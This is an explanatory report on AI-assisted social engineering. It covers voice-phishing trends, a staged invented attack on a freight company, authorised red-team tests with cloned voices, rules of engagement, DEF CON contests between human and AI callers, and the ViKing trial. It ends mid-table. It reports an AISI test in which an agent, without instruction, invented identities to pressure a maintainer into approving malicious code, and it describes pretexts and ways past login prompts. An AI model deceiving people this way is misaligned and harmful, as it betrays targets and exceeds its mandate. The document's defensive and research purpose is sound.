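# Social engineering of staff by AI systems: simulated attacks, real incidents and rules of engagement

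## How a conversation becomes a break-in, and how it is simulated

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving information, access or approval. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives a narrow definition, tricking someone into revealing something like a password, and a wider one that also covers unauthorised access and fraud. The practice is much older than AI and often doesn't use it. In 2026 a hacker took the personal data of more than six million people from the Dutch telecoms company Odido with a phone call to a customer support agent and a fake login page. *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) reports the security researcher Troy Hunt's remark that the hacker had used no AI. Language models can now do much of what that caller did, including writing the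 messages, speaking in someone else's voice, and keeping the exchange going for as long as the target stays on the line.

A pretext is the false identity and story that a caller or writer uses, such as a new colleague who cannot log in. Voice phishing, or vishing, is social engineering by telephone or other voice call. A deception is multi-turn when it runs over several exchanges and the deceiver adapts each message to the target's last reply.

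### Why a live exchange differs from an email

The writer of a phishing email has to guess in advance what will reassure the reader, and a mail filter can inspect the text before anyone sees it. A caller can respond to the employee's doubts as they come up. If the employee asks why the request did not come through the usual form, the caller can give a reason, then try another if the first is unconvincing. The caller can also send an email during the call, so that the email and the call seem to confirm each other.

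Voice phishing began 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025, while software flaws remained the most common way in, at 32%. Email phishing began 6%, down from 14% the year before, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Mandiant's explanation is that interactive attacks are much harder for automated technical controls to stop. *A Familiar Voice At The Castle Gate* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which voice-phishing intrusions doubled in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. It also cites Verizon's finding that text-message and phone lures worked about 40% more often than email lures in simulated attacks.

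Jurgen Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, told CyberScoop that live deception takes more time and requires skill at impersonation, especially against a help desk, the staff or system that resets passwords and restores access for employees. AI makes this easier. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act over many steps. Experts in The National's *AI agents are helping criminals to commit cyber crimes more cheaply* (2026) say an agent can remember what a target said earlier, change its approach when the target questions a payment, and run many conversations at once. One of them, Vladislav Tushkanov of the security company Kaspersky, cautioned that an agent that writes convincing text may still fail to impersonate someone reliably or finish every stage of a scam without supervision.

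*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated such exchanges by having one language model play a scammer and another an ordinary user. The study covered ten kinds of fraud, eight models and two languages, and produced 18,648 dialogues of up to ten turns each. Human annotators checked how each dialogue ended, and the scammer reached its goal in only about 4% to 5% of them. The figure is weak evidence about people, because a model played the target and the researchers left out models that refused the scammer's role at the first turn. They warn against reading it as an estimate of real scams. The tactics in the dialogues are more useful. Defenders answered urgency with delay, checked claims of authority independently, and resisted the attackers' very frequent attempts to move the exchange to another channel. An employee can use all three defences without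 deciding whether a voice is genuine.

### An invented attack, stage by stage

In *Beyond Data Privacy*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) divide a social-engineering attack into investigation, planning, contact and execution, and argue that language models can help with all four. Dividing it into slightly more stages makes it easier to see where a safeguard could act. In an imaginary example, an attacker wants the customer contracts of a freight company whose staff use an AI assistant connected to their email, documents and software code.

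The attacker begins by collecting names, job titles and reporting lines from the company's website and professional networks, along with a recorded conference talk by a regional manager. A language model can sort this material in minutes. Attackers may not need this much information. In the third quarter of 2026, Cisco Talos incident responders dealt with several attackers who posed as IT support and apparently knew little beyond names and email addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026). The attackers seemed to be looking for any employee who would go along. A company can do little to stop research into public material, but it can decide never to accept knowledge of a manager's name or a project title as proof of identity.

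The attacker then makes contact. The help desk gets a call from the "regional manager", who says she is travelling and has lost her phone. AI can imitate her voice using the conference recording, and an automated caller can try a dozen colleagues if the first does not pick up. Some calls can be blocked before they reach anyone. In *How one telecom company handled phone phishing and a CEO faker*, Hurley describes how staff at DirecTech, a provider of outsourced IT services, blocked the network addresses behind scam calls because the scammers kept changing their phone numbers. Callers who disguise their network location can get past such a block.

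Once the help-desk agent is listening, the caller builds trust by naming the right supervisor, complaining about the right software and apologising for the trouble. A language model can keep this story consistent and have an answer ready for each question. Staff can counter this by hanging up and calling back on a number already on file, and DirecTech now has staff confirm identities on a second, internal channel. A skilled attacker tries to prevent such checks. In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) uses the term "decision compression" for deliberately reducing the time and channels a target has for checking, through a deadline, a demand for secrecy or a second message that occupies the channel the target might have used. Ashraf also predicts, as a still untested hypothesis, that attackers will learn to answer the verification call themselves in a cloned voice.

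The caller then asks the agent to reset the password and register a new phone, which sounds routine. If the agent hesitates, an AI caller can give another reason or ask for a smaller favour. Whether the agent gives way depends a good deal on how the company runs the desk. McWalters (2026), in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter*, notes that companies often judge help desks by average call time, which rewards speed over checking. *Your Service Desk Agents Can’t Out-Talk an AI*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that the agent should not make the final identity decision. A recovery procedure that no agent can waive would stop this caller, however convincing the voice.

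If the agent complies, the attacker has access. Multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof besides the password, doesn't prevent this, because the help desk has just registered the attacker's phone as the second proof. A hardware key defeats a fake login page that would capture a texted code, but it doesn't protect the account if the help desk can be persuaded to replace it. Security teams then have to detect the break-in, and Gartner, a research company, advises them to compare account recoveries with new devices, changes of privilege and payments, according to IT-Online's *Social engineering with deepfakes on the rise* (2026). Meanwhile, AI can help the attacker read through the manager's mailbox.

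The last stage is the pivot, in which the attacker uses access gained from one person or system to reach another. The attacker writes to an administrator from the manager's real account, or asks the AI assistant for documents the manager is allowed to open. Defenders may have very little time to respond. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between a first break-in and its hand-over to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Its examples of such break-ins are malicious advertisements and similar tricks, so the figure may not carry over to phone calls. Still, it is a reason for companies to set limits beforehand, especially on how much any single account can access.

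### What surrounds an AI assistant

How far the attacker can get with the manager's account depends on what the company has connected to its assistant, since the model is a small part of the deployment.

| Person or system | Role around the assistant | What an attacker could gain there |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Decide who uses the assistant and which data it may read | New users, new connections, wider permissions |
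| Help desk | Restores passwords and second proofs of identity | A working login in an employee's name, perhaps an administrator's |
| Connected applications | Supply email, documents and customer records | Data from several sources through one account |
| Access tokens | Let one program use another without a password | Entry with no login prompt |
| Code repositories | Store the company's software and its history | Secrets left in the code, or a way to change what the company runs |
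| Outside suppliers | Run applications and hold keys for their customers | A route into many companies at once |

Attackers already use several of these routes. Kutscher describes groups that steal long-lived access tokens, or take keys from a software supplier and use them to enter its customers' systems. Mandiant found malware that looked for AI command-line tools on a victim's machine and used them to search for tokens, including those for code repositories. Help Net Security reports that in one case a script searched a Mac's password store for Claude Code credentials, though investigators saw no sign that the attacker used them. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding assistant.

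Connections between tools also carry a risk. Du and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a malicious weather tool was attached to the same AI agent as a legitimate banking tool and used it to get the user's account balances. This didn't require deceiving a bank employee. The attacker who got into the Mac also did so through software, a disguised application, without a phone call. The full sequence from a conversation to a company's AI tools is therefore an inference from cases that each show part of it, though each step is ordinary.

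### Three degrees of AI involvement

News reports of "AI vishing" cover quite different things, and it helps to ask who or what decides the next sentence.

In some attacks a human does the talking and AI supplies only the voice. *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (Astranova and Issa, 2024) describes a security test from late 2023 in which Mandiant's testers called a client's staff in the cloned voice of a colleague, who had agreed to it. A consultant explains in ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* that software can now clone a voice live, so the caller can respond to questions in it.

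Figueiredo and Carvalho (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a fully automated caller from publicly available parts. One program turned the target's speech into text, a language model composed the reply, and another program spoke it. In an experiment with 240 participants, the system persuaded many to disclose sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about vishing. Models have improved a great deal since 2024. Although the calls were automated, people had chosen the targets and the aim, and had built the system to deceive.

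An AI agent can also deceive people without being told to. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes July 2026 tests in which AISI gave agents a hacking challenge and open internet access. Without any instruction to deceive, one agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, but a human reviewer refused.

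The distinction matters because a human speaking through a cloned voice can make only so many calls a day, and an automated caller does not have that limit. When an agent starts deceiving someone without being instructed to, its operator may not even know that it is talking to an outsider.

Published counts rarely separate the three. In a Gartner survey of 297 security chiefs from spring 2026, reported by IT-Online, 41% said their organisation had seen at least one incident in the previous year involving a deepfake in an audio call with an employee. That figure covers only the voice, since either a person or a language model could have supplied the words. Much of the damage still involves none of this. Looking back on 2025, Kutscher declined to call it a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic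 failures.

### Penetration tests, phishing exercises and red teams

Companies can find out how they would fare by having someone attack them with permission. The tests differ in what they look for.

In a penetration test, testers look for as many weaknesses as possible within an agreed area, according to Nexus SecOps' *Chapter 41*, part of an online security handbook. They can test staff as well as software. TechTarget's *social engineering penetration testing* describes this as trying typical scams on employees to learn how vulnerable the organisation is. In a phishing exercise, which is simpler, the company sends its own staff harmless lures and counts how many people click.

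In a red-team engagement, also called an adversary simulation, testers pursue a realistic attacker's goal while trying to go unnoticed. They typically start with social engineering, according to Evolve Security's *Social Engineering Assessment*, and then use the access they gain to work toward that goal.

At the freight company, a phishing exercise would measure the click rate. A penetration test of the help desk would show whether its agents reset passwords for strangers. A red team would use the reset account to try to reach the customer contracts, which would also test whether the security staff, who may not know about the exercise, notice the intrusion. A red team exercise is therefore the best of the three for judging business impact, the loss the organisation would suffer if the attack were real. Mandiant recommends using red team exercises to measure how long defenders take to detect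 and respond to interactive social engineering. Its own red teams now also try prompt injection, which means planting instructions where an AI system will read them and may follow them.

A tester who persuades an employee to reveal a password does what a criminal does, but is authorised to do so under written rules of engagement. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines these rules as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before a security test starts, that let the testers carry out defined activities without asking permission again. The rules state who and what the testers may target, by which means, and when they must stop.

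These rules are easier to write for a human caller. In Mandiant's 2023 test, the client could review the pretext before anyone dialled. A language model that composes its own replies may depart from an approved pretext mid-call. AISI's agents had no approved pretext because AISI had not expected them to approach anyone. AISI had also given them no instruction against social engineering.

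## Security tests that used a cloned voice

Security firms have used cloned voices to test their clients' staff since at least late 2023, and several have published short accounts of the results. The accounts are partly advertising, but they show which safeguards failed.

### One call to a senior leader

Organisations pay Rob Shapland, an ethical hacker, to break into their systems. In TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack*, he describes a red-team engagement for a large business that asked him to get into a senior leader's email account. He needed the man's email address and password, and a way past multi-factor authentication. The address was public. The man's details had appeared in several data breaches elsewhere, apparently with the same password on more than one account. Shapland guessed that the man also used it at work, and he was right.

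The login set off a prompt in Microsoft Authenticator, the phone app the company used as a second check. To approve the login, the user had to type a two-digit number from the login screen into the app. This makes accidental approval harder than with a plain "approve" button, because someone who isn't looking at the login screen doesn't know the number. Shapland rang the leader in the cloned voice of a senior member of the company's IT team, whose hour-long conference talk was on YouTube. Shapland said that account maintenance had caused the prompt and told the leader the number, which the leader entered.

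Shapland now had the man's email and his files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. Shapland says the account held a great deal of valuable information because the man had worked at the company for 15 years. Over that much time, colleagues and clients also get used to trusting messages from an address. Shapland points out that a criminal could have used the real account to get them to open malicious documents or authorise payments. The company could have reduced part of this risk by moving old mail out of the live account.

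The cloned voice played a part only in the second of the two failures. If the leader had used a different password at work, or the company had checked staff passwords against known breaches, Shapland would have had no prompt to explain. Hardware keys or passkeys that work only on a particular device would address the second failure, and McWalters advises companies to use them instead of texted codes and phone prompts, starting with executives. An employee who logs in this way has no number to type in for a caller, because the proof must come from the employee's own key or device during the login.

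### Earlier tests, and one that failed

Mandiant's exercise of late 2023 is old by the standards of voice cloning, and its testers described the cloned voice as only passably realistic. They wanted initial access to the client's internal network. Astranova and Issa explain that the testers imitated a member of the client's security team and looked for staff who would recognise the voice and had useful permissions. Some calls went to voicemail. The first person to answer was a security administrator who reported to the person they were imitating and greeted the caller as "boss".

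The caller said there was a fault in the VPN, the software that connects staff to the company network from outside. The story was easy to believe because the client's VPN supplier had recently had a worldwide outage. The administrator trusted the voice and dismissed warnings from both the Edge browser and Windows' built-in SmartScreen filter to download and run the testers' program. A company could prevent this by removing the option to dismiss such warnings, at least on the computers of people who run its security.

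The test ended when the program ran. Astranova and Issa also describe how attackers in general could go further with cloned voices. For instance, an attacker could record an administrator during a call and clone that voice next, or search a compromised computer for voicemails and recorded meetings. The attacker could then move from exploiting trust in one person to exploiting trust in another, but the exercise did not try this.

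A third firm used voicemail instead of live calls. NetSPI's *The Rapid Evolution of AI Voice Cloning and its Implications for Cybersecurity* describes a test meant to show how easily a criminal could trick employees into giving up access to a system. A manager on the client's help desk agreed to take part, and NetSPI cloned his voice from a short recorded conversation. The testers left several employees a voicemail in that voice, asking them to sign in and look at a security ticket. One employee signed in on a fake page that captured the login details. NetSPI does not describe using those details, so the test does not show whether a second login check would have stopped an intruder.

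The limits of the software help explain the use of voicemail. In *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, Alobera, López and Lasa recall that when they began their research at the security firm NCC Group, most tools could only alter recordings or read typed text aloud. A caller had to use stock sentences or pause unnaturally before each reply. They built a system that converts a tester's speech as the tester talks and found that it ran on modest equipment. In tests for clients, their calls have since led staff to reset passwords and change the email addresses on accounts. They report that many of these tests succeeded but do not say how many failed.

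In one published test, the attack failed. In 2024 Nick Talken, chief executive of the chemistry software company Albert Invent, asked the security firm Coalfire how his staff would respond to an attacker who had cloned his voice. According to Coalfire's *What would happen if an attacker cloned your CEO's voice with AI*, the testers left voicemails for nine people in engineering roles outside working hours, then emailed them a link to a fake login page. All nine opened the email and two clicked the link, but nobody entered a password. Coalfire credits the staff's habit of double-checking, the company's multi-factor authentication and its practice of giving each account as little access as possible. Only the double-checking was relevant to this result, because the other two measures protect a company after someone has given a password away.

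| Test | Goal | Who was contacted | Safeguard that failed or held | Access gained | What the client changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechTarget (undated) | A senior leader's email | The leader, by live call | Failed: a reused password, then the number prompt | Email and shared files | Not stated |
| Astranova and Issa (late 2023) | A foothold in the internal network | A security administrator, by live call | Failed: two software warnings that the user could dismiss | One workstation | Not stated |
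| NetSPI (undated) | An employee's login | Several employees, by voicemail | Failed: one employee trusted the voice and the link | One set of login details | Not stated |
| Coalfire (2024) | Logins of technical staff | Nine people, by voicemail and email | Held: staff suspicion | None | Broader training, including fake video and text messages |

The last column shows a weakness in this literature. A test is worth its cost only if the client fixes something, but the three accounts of successful attacks end with general advice to readers, and none reports a second test to check whether a fix worked.

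Some of the advice is also outdated. NetSPI suggests a live video call in which the caller holds up an identity document. But Brandon Kovacs, a consultant at the security firm Bishop Fox, swapped his face for a friend's on live video in a 2024 demonstration described in the firm's *Cyber Mirage*. Astranova and Issa recommended in 2024 that staff learn to notice odd pauses and background noise, but listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) correctly identified scam calls as AI or human only 37.5% of the time. Bishop Fox recommends calling back or agreeing on a passcode in advance, which is easier for the listener. But passcodes can leak too. Stephanie Carruthers, who runs simulated attacks for IBM's clients, told Kosinski in *Scam (increasingly) likely* that her team once talked an employee into revealing the company's rotating code word. She recommends requiring several proofs of identity.

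### What a single successful call proves

A successful test proves that an attack path existed. If the managers of Shapland's client believed that the phone prompt protected their senior staff, one call was enough to disprove that, and they could act on the result without a statistical sample.

These tests are much weaker evidence of how often such a call would work. NetSPI reached "several" employees and fooled one, and Mandiant does not say how many people it called before the administrator answered. Coalfire gives complete figures, but nine people are too few to support Talken's conclusion that the test proved his company ready. If each of the nine had a 28% chance of giving up a password, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would hold out would be 0.72⁹, or about 5%. A company whose staff give in more than a quarter of the time could therefore still get a perfect result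 by chance.

Firms also choose which cases to publish. Every firm here sells the kind of test it describes, so a story in which a cloned voice fools an experienced employee is good publicity. Even Coalfire's failure reflects well on its client. *Deepfakes, Disguises, and Deliveries*, an episode of the podcast Now That's IT, credits Shapland with more than 200 successful authorised break-ins, by various methods. His article describes one of them and none of the attempts in which somebody hung up.

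None of the firms reports making the same call in an ordinary voice, so their accounts give little evidence of how much the cloned voice added. Mandiant may well have the data for a comparison, since its testers call clients' staff both with and without cloned voices, according to The Defender's Advantage Podcast's *Vishing in the Wild*. But its published case includes no figures comparing the two.

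Testers do very well with ordinary voices in some settings. Carruthers told Kosinski that her team has succeeded "every single time" it has called a client's help desk posing as an employee who needs a password reset, so a cloned voice couldn't raise its success rate there. CovertSwarm's *The one where we pulled off the holiday hangover heist* describes how a tester posing as an employee just back from holiday persuaded a support team to reset a password and register a new phone. In *Voices of deception*, Larsen (2024) describes how testers from the Australian firm CyberCX took over a customer's account after a few emails and a phone call. Neither source mentions a cloned voice.

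A cloned voice probably matters most when the target knows the person being imitated. The administrator in Mandiant's test recognised the boss's voice and relaxed before the caller had explained anything. A stranger claiming to be the boss would surely have had a harder time. Shapland's case is less clear because he does not say whether the senior leader knew the IT manager well enough to recognise him. A confident stranger claiming to be from IT might have persuaded the leader to type in the same two digits. The clone may add very little at a large company's help desk, where the agent has often never spoken to the employee.

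To measure the effect of a cloned voice, a firm would have to use one pretext on similar employees and randomly assign them to hear either the cloned voice or an ordinary one. The large experiment that comes closest, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), did not do this. It gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls. Compliance was highest for the cloned voice of a sister in distress, with 36.1% of participants saying they would or might do as she asked. But the sister's story differed from the others, and a donation appeal in a human voice reached 32.6%. The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, concludes that what the caller says and how persuasively matters more than a perfect voice. Participants were judging a scenario in a survey, so the percentages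 don't carry over to employees at work, but they are a reason to doubt that the cloned voice was the main reason the client tests succeeded.

The uncertainty matters mainly when the client decides what to spend money on. Software that detects synthetic speech would help only against cloned voices, while a rule against entering a login number at a caller's request would have stopped Shapland whatever voice the call used.

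### Why the tester stops at the door

Once inside, a tester could read the senior leader's email, copy it, or send a payment request to see who obeys. Testers normally stop earlier, once they have proof of access, which is evidence that they could have read or changed something, gathered without doing either. In the earlier freight company example, a tester who reached the folder of customer contracts might record the folder's name, the number of files in it and the account's permission to open them, without reading any of the contracts.

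The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Post Exploitation* is the fullest industry guide to how testers should handle the systems and data they reach. Under the guide, testers working on their own computers may not download data that is regulated by law, and may show only details such as file permissions, record counts and file names. Testers must also log every action, undo their changes where they can, and keep usable passwords out of the report. Once the client accepts the report, they must destroy everything they gathered and prove that they did.

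This restraint protects people who never agreed to a test, since a mailbox that someone has used for 15 years contains messages from colleagues, clients and perhaps a doctor or a spouse. If the tester copies the messages, the company's secrets are also on an outside firm's computers, where someone else could steal them. Reading further usually teaches the client nothing new about the safeguard that failed. Shapland, for example, had already got past the phone prompt when the mailbox opened. The guide does let testers use private data they come across to get further into a system, but only under two conditions. The company's policies must make clear that it owns the data and may search connected machines, and the client must confirm that all employees have read and understood those policies.

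Microsoft applies a similar limit to outside researchers who look for flaws in its online services. They may not exploit a flaw beyond an initial proof of concept, and if they come across data they have no right to see, they must stop at once, report it and delete it. A client can authorise a hired tester in writing to go further. An adviser in a video from PlexTrac, which makes software for test reports, recommends writing the target into the rules of engagement so that the tester knows when to stop, which for some clients is after gaining control of an administrator's account.

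Mandiant's exercise ended on one workstation, so it did not test whether the client's defenders would have noticed an intruder moving on from there, or whether the network would have contained one. CovertSwarm went further. After the first tester deceived the help desk, a second joined, and together they searched for project data, client information and access tokens. They say their goal was to show how quickly an attacker could do serious damage, not to steal. The client learned more from this search, but it also exposed more of other people's information to the testers. Whether the added knowledge justifies the exposure depends on what the client wants to learn. The client has to decide this before the call, because a tester who is already inside has a strong incentive to keep looking.

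Testers also have to undo the changes they make to prove access. CyberCX's testers had replaced a real customer's phone number with their own. At the end of the exercise, Larsen writes, they rang the employees they had deceived, explained what had happened and asked them to restore the number. Larsen does not say whether the customer, who was not CyberCX's client, knew about any of this.

### From access to business impact

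If a tester reports only a technical failure, such as an employee approving a false login prompt, a board of directors may not see why it matters. To show the business impact, the tester has to explain what a criminal could have done with the access. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard bases the value of a compromised machine on how sensitive its data is and how useful it would be for getting further into the network. The same criteria work for an account, and the senior leader's was valuable on both counts because it held years of documents and could be used to send messages that people would believe.

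Shapland might therefore report to his client that an outsider with an old password and one phone call could read a senior leader's email and shared files, and could write to clients in the leader's name. The test demonstrated the access, and the false messages are a reasonable inference because anyone who controls an account can send email from it. Shapland did not test whether a client would have paid a false invoice, so that remains a guess. He also writes that an attacker in a Microsoft business account, especially one with high privileges, could spread ransomware through a company fairly easily. That may be true in general, but he does not say what privileges this leader had, so ransomware would belong in the report as a possibility to investigate.

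A finding is harder to dismiss when the report separates the access testers gained from the losses an attacker might have caused. If the report opens with a hypothetical ransomware disaster, the IT department can reply that the network would have contained it, and the discussion shifts away from the phone call that worked. Estimating the loss in money requires even more assumptions, such as how long the intruder would have gone unnoticed.

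### Asking the person whose voice it is

NetSPI's policy is to use a cloned voice only with the explicit consent of the person it belongs to. The client's permission for the test does not cover the use of an employee's voice. An employer can let testers attack its systems and deceive its staff, but an employee's family, and perhaps his bank, also recognise him by his voice. After the test, colleagues may associate him with the deception.

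Other firms describe similar arrangements with varying clarity. Talken asked Coalfire to clone his own voice. Astranova and Issa write that the client gave explicit permission to use "their voice", which most naturally means that the person imitated agreed. Alobera and colleagues had Siân John's consent to clone her voice for a public demonstration, and consent to display her phone number on the call. They don't say whether the senior staff whose voices they copy in client tests also consented. Shapland doesn't say whether the IT manager in the YouTube video knew that his voice would be used.

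A test can still be realistic when the person whose voice is cloned has consented, because it measures the reactions of employees who don't know about it. Consent doesn't require special recordings either. Coalfire had Talken's agreement and still built the clone from public videos, as an attacker would. Consent also helps if a suspicious employee calls the real manager to check, because a manager who knows about the test can respond sensibly instead of raising a false alarm.

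It is harder to know whether an employee can freely refuse to have their voice cloned. A help-desk manager whose employer has hired the testers may feel less able to refuse than a chief executive who proposes the test himself, and NetSPI doesn't explain how it asked the manager. To make the request fair, testers would at least need to give the person a real option to say no and tell them which pretext will be used and when the voice model will be deleted. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's rule on destroying gathered data could reasonably cover the model too, since it remains usable long after the test.

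NetSPI also limits what the cloned voice may say. It avoids threats of job loss and family emergencies, and tries to make its messages as forgettable as possible. This spares employees distress but leaves out some of the most effective lies. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, people complied most often with the story of a relative in distress and least often with ordinary account-support stories of the kind NetSPI prefers. If staff resist a polite voicemail about a security ticket, their organisation still doesn't know how they would respond to a less scrupulous caller.

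## AI callers in contests and controlled trials

In the client tests, a person chose the words even when software supplied the voice. An AI system that conducts the whole call has to understand what the employee says and reply before the employee loses patience. Most public evidence on how well such systems do this comes from contests at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and from experiments with paid volunteers.

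### How an automated call works

An automated call runs three programs in a loop: speech to text, a language model, and text to speech. At each turn, the model's input is the conversation so far and a description of the role it is playing. The model also has to determine when to stop, either because it has the information or because the employee clearly won't give it.

Each of the three programs takes time, and the employee hears their combined delay as silence. In ViKing, which Figueiredo and Carvalho built in 2024, the silence averaged 2.1 seconds or less in three quarters of the calls. Designers can shorten it by starting the voice before the model has finished writing. ViKing did this, but most participants still noticed delays.

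It is harder to tell when the other person has finished speaking. People pause to think or look something up, and a program that treats a short pause as the end of a turn will interrupt them. Waiting longer reduces interruptions but lengthens the silences. ViKing's designers kept the wait short, so the bot sometimes talked over people. The problem was worst when participants read out a password or an identity number one character at a time, because the bot took the first few characters for the whole answer and they had to start again. This happened in only 45 of 720 calls, but calls seeking a password failed more often when it did.

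A bot can also talk too much. In about half of ViKing's calls, its replies averaged more than 15 seconds, although the researchers had instructed the model to be concise. One participant suggested that the bot would have sounded more natural if it had occasionally said "mhm" while the other person was speaking. People do this without thinking, so its absence can reveal that a caller is a machine even when the voice is convincing.

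### A match between people and a machine

DEF CON has hosted a voice-phishing contest for over a decade. Teams of one to three people phone employees of real companies from a soundproof booth in front of an audience, according to DEF CON's *SE Community (SEC) Vishing Competition / #SECVC*. They research their company in advance, then have 22 minutes to collect facts, called objectives, that earn points. McKay's *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks* gives examples such as which antivirus software the staff use, how they lock up at night and what happens to old keycards. The most prized objective is to get an employee to open a web address, which a criminal could use to install malware, as Wintermeyer's *Vishing* explains. The jury also awards points for the research and for good costumes.

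In August 2024 the organisers, Stephanie Carruthers of IBM and her husband JC, president of the security firm Snowfensive, staged a match between themselves and an AI caller. They named it the John Henry Competition, after the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. Lisa Flynn, a human systems engineer, and the cybersecurity author Perry Carpenter had built the AI caller from cheap commercial services.

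The bot collected 17 objectives and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450, according to Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*. The humans averaged 125 points per objective and the bot about 85. The humans had prepared a pretext that let them ask for the most valuable facts at the start of the call, while the bot worked up to them. People in the room, including other contestants, had assumed the bot was winning because it scored so often.

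Carpenter concludes that strategy made the difference, and that a designer can write a better strategy into the bot's instructions. That is plausible, but the bot would have won the match with one more objective of average value. A contest between two people and one bot, with 22 minutes each, is too small to show whether people or bots are better. Experiments that give AI and human persuaders the same task many times, mostly in writing, are better suited to that.

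Carpenter also writes that the bot passed the Turing test in the real world, since none of the people it called hesitated. But nobody asked them whether they thought the caller was human, and an employee who took it for an automated survey and answered anyway would have sounded much the same as one who took it for a person. Carpenter's employer, KnowBe4, sells security training and benefits from an alarming result.

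The winners were worried too. JC Carruthers told McKay that AI would let scammers operate at scale without a call centre full of staff. Volunteers and local police can find and shut down a scam call centre because it occupies a building. According to the summary of *John Henry vs. the chatbot*, IBM's podcast episode about the match, Stephanie Carruthers had not thought a chatbot could scam her until she competed against one.

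### Bots without a human opponent

In 2025 the organisers added a contest only for AI callers, the Battle of the Bots. Five teams built bots that phoned real people and tried to collect objectives. The builders could listen and manage their bots from the booth, but not speak. The judges, who included Carpenter and Stephanie Carruthers, scored technical innovation and creativity as well as objectives, so the winning bot was not necessarily the most persuasive. The winners, two consultants from the security firm DirectDefense, give no scores in their account, *Hacking the Human Voice*.

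Descriptions of the calls differ. DirectDefense reports that its bot replied in under 0.8 seconds and that the conversations felt natural. Wintermeyer, who watched the contest, thought delay was the biggest problem, with some replies taking several seconds. Some teams had their bots blame the phone line at the start of the call, or fill the gaps with a "hmm". One bot was insulting, and others kept repeating the same question. The two accounts may both be right, since Wintermeyer was describing all the teams and DirectDefense only its own entry. Both also report that a bot persuaded someone to open a web address, and they probably mean the same call. The page was harmless, and DirectDefense's bot confirmed that it had opened by getting the person to read out an error code from it.

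Wintermeyer also saw the reverse in that year's human contest, where the jury asked callers to imitate a bot and to announce at the start that the call was automated. Many employees cooperated anyway, and some gave the supposed machine commands, such as asking it to repeat itself. Wintermeyer gives no counts, and callers imitating a bot could still use human judgement. But companies use automated calls for ordinary business, so employees may have no reason to be suspicious when they recognise one. If so, requiring AI callers to identify themselves as AI would protect people less than one might hope.

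The Social Engineering Community, which runs these contests, describes the Battle of the Bots on its website as its newest competition. Two accounts of the calls at DEF CON 34 in August 2026 cover the human teams and do not mention a contest between bots. OneSource's *What DEF CON 34’s social engineering challenge revealed about trust* describes employees who explained their security training to the caller, then answered questions about the company's chat software and how staff respond to a stolen laptop. OneSource attributes this to people knowing that a password is sensitive but not thinking of such details in the same way.

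The other account comes from a firm whose staff competed. CovertSwarm's *What the Swarm brought home from DEF CON 34* (2026) concludes that simple pretexts, with urgency and a human touch, consistently beat elaborate scripts. CovertSwarm sells human-led testing, so it has a reason to praise the human touch. The success of simple pretexts is also a concern with AI callers, because a simple story is the easiest for a bot to keep straight.

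### Companies that never agreed to a test

Unlike clients that hire a red team and agree to the rules of engagement, the companies called in the DEF CON contests had agreed to nothing, and most of them probably never learned of the calls. The organisers told McKay in 2024 that they don't warn the companies because a warning might affect the result. They don't inform them afterwards either, to protect the workers who answered.

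The organisers set fairly strict limits. Contestants may not ask for passwords or personal information, use a story that relies on fear, or pose as the police or another outside authority. According to Wintermeyer, they also may not call private mobile phones, and the bots could not use the voice of a real chief executive. A referee controls the phone line. The day after the 2024 match, in a talk elsewhere at the conference, Carpenter demonstrated a second bot that simulated a kidnapper's call. The ban on stories that rely on fear would have excluded this call from the contest.

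Because of these limits, a high score shows only that employees will tell a friendly stranger a lot about how their company works. An attacker could use those facts to make a later call more convincing. The score doesn't show that the same employees would give away a password, because nobody asked them for one. It is also weak evidence of how they would respond to a criminal who threatened them.

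Nobody may record the contest calls. JC Carruthers says on DeleteMe's podcast *This Week on What the Hack* that a recording would count as wiretapping. The rule protects the employees but also prevents anyone outside the room from checking how well a bot did. Wintermeyer estimates that about 30% of the calls in the 2025 human contest ended quickly with nothing gained and that the rest produced something useful. This is one observer's impression, and there is no comparable figure for the bots.

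A member of the audience told DeleteMe that the contestants help companies learn where they are vulnerable. But under the organisers' policy, a company learns this only if an employee raises the alarm, as a man at Southwest Airlines did in 2025. He had answered several questions before he realised he was being too open and ended the call. Stephanie Carruthers says her favourite moments are when an employee stops the caller and the audience applauds.

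### The ViKing trial

In the 2024 trial of ViKing, an AI caller, Figueiredo and Carvalho used invented secrets so that they could count every call without exposing a real company. They recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each played a secretary at a fictitious company and could consult a page of company information, some of it public and some sensitive. Each then took three calls from ViKing, in random order. Two had harmless aims, such as a courier's request for the company's address. In the third, the bot tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's login details or the secretary's social security number. Participants had opted in to studies that involve deception, but they did not know that the callers were AI or that one of them was malicious.

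The researchers ran four groups of 60 people, one after another, and gave each group a stronger warning than the last.

| Group | Instructions | Disclosed sensitive information | Share |
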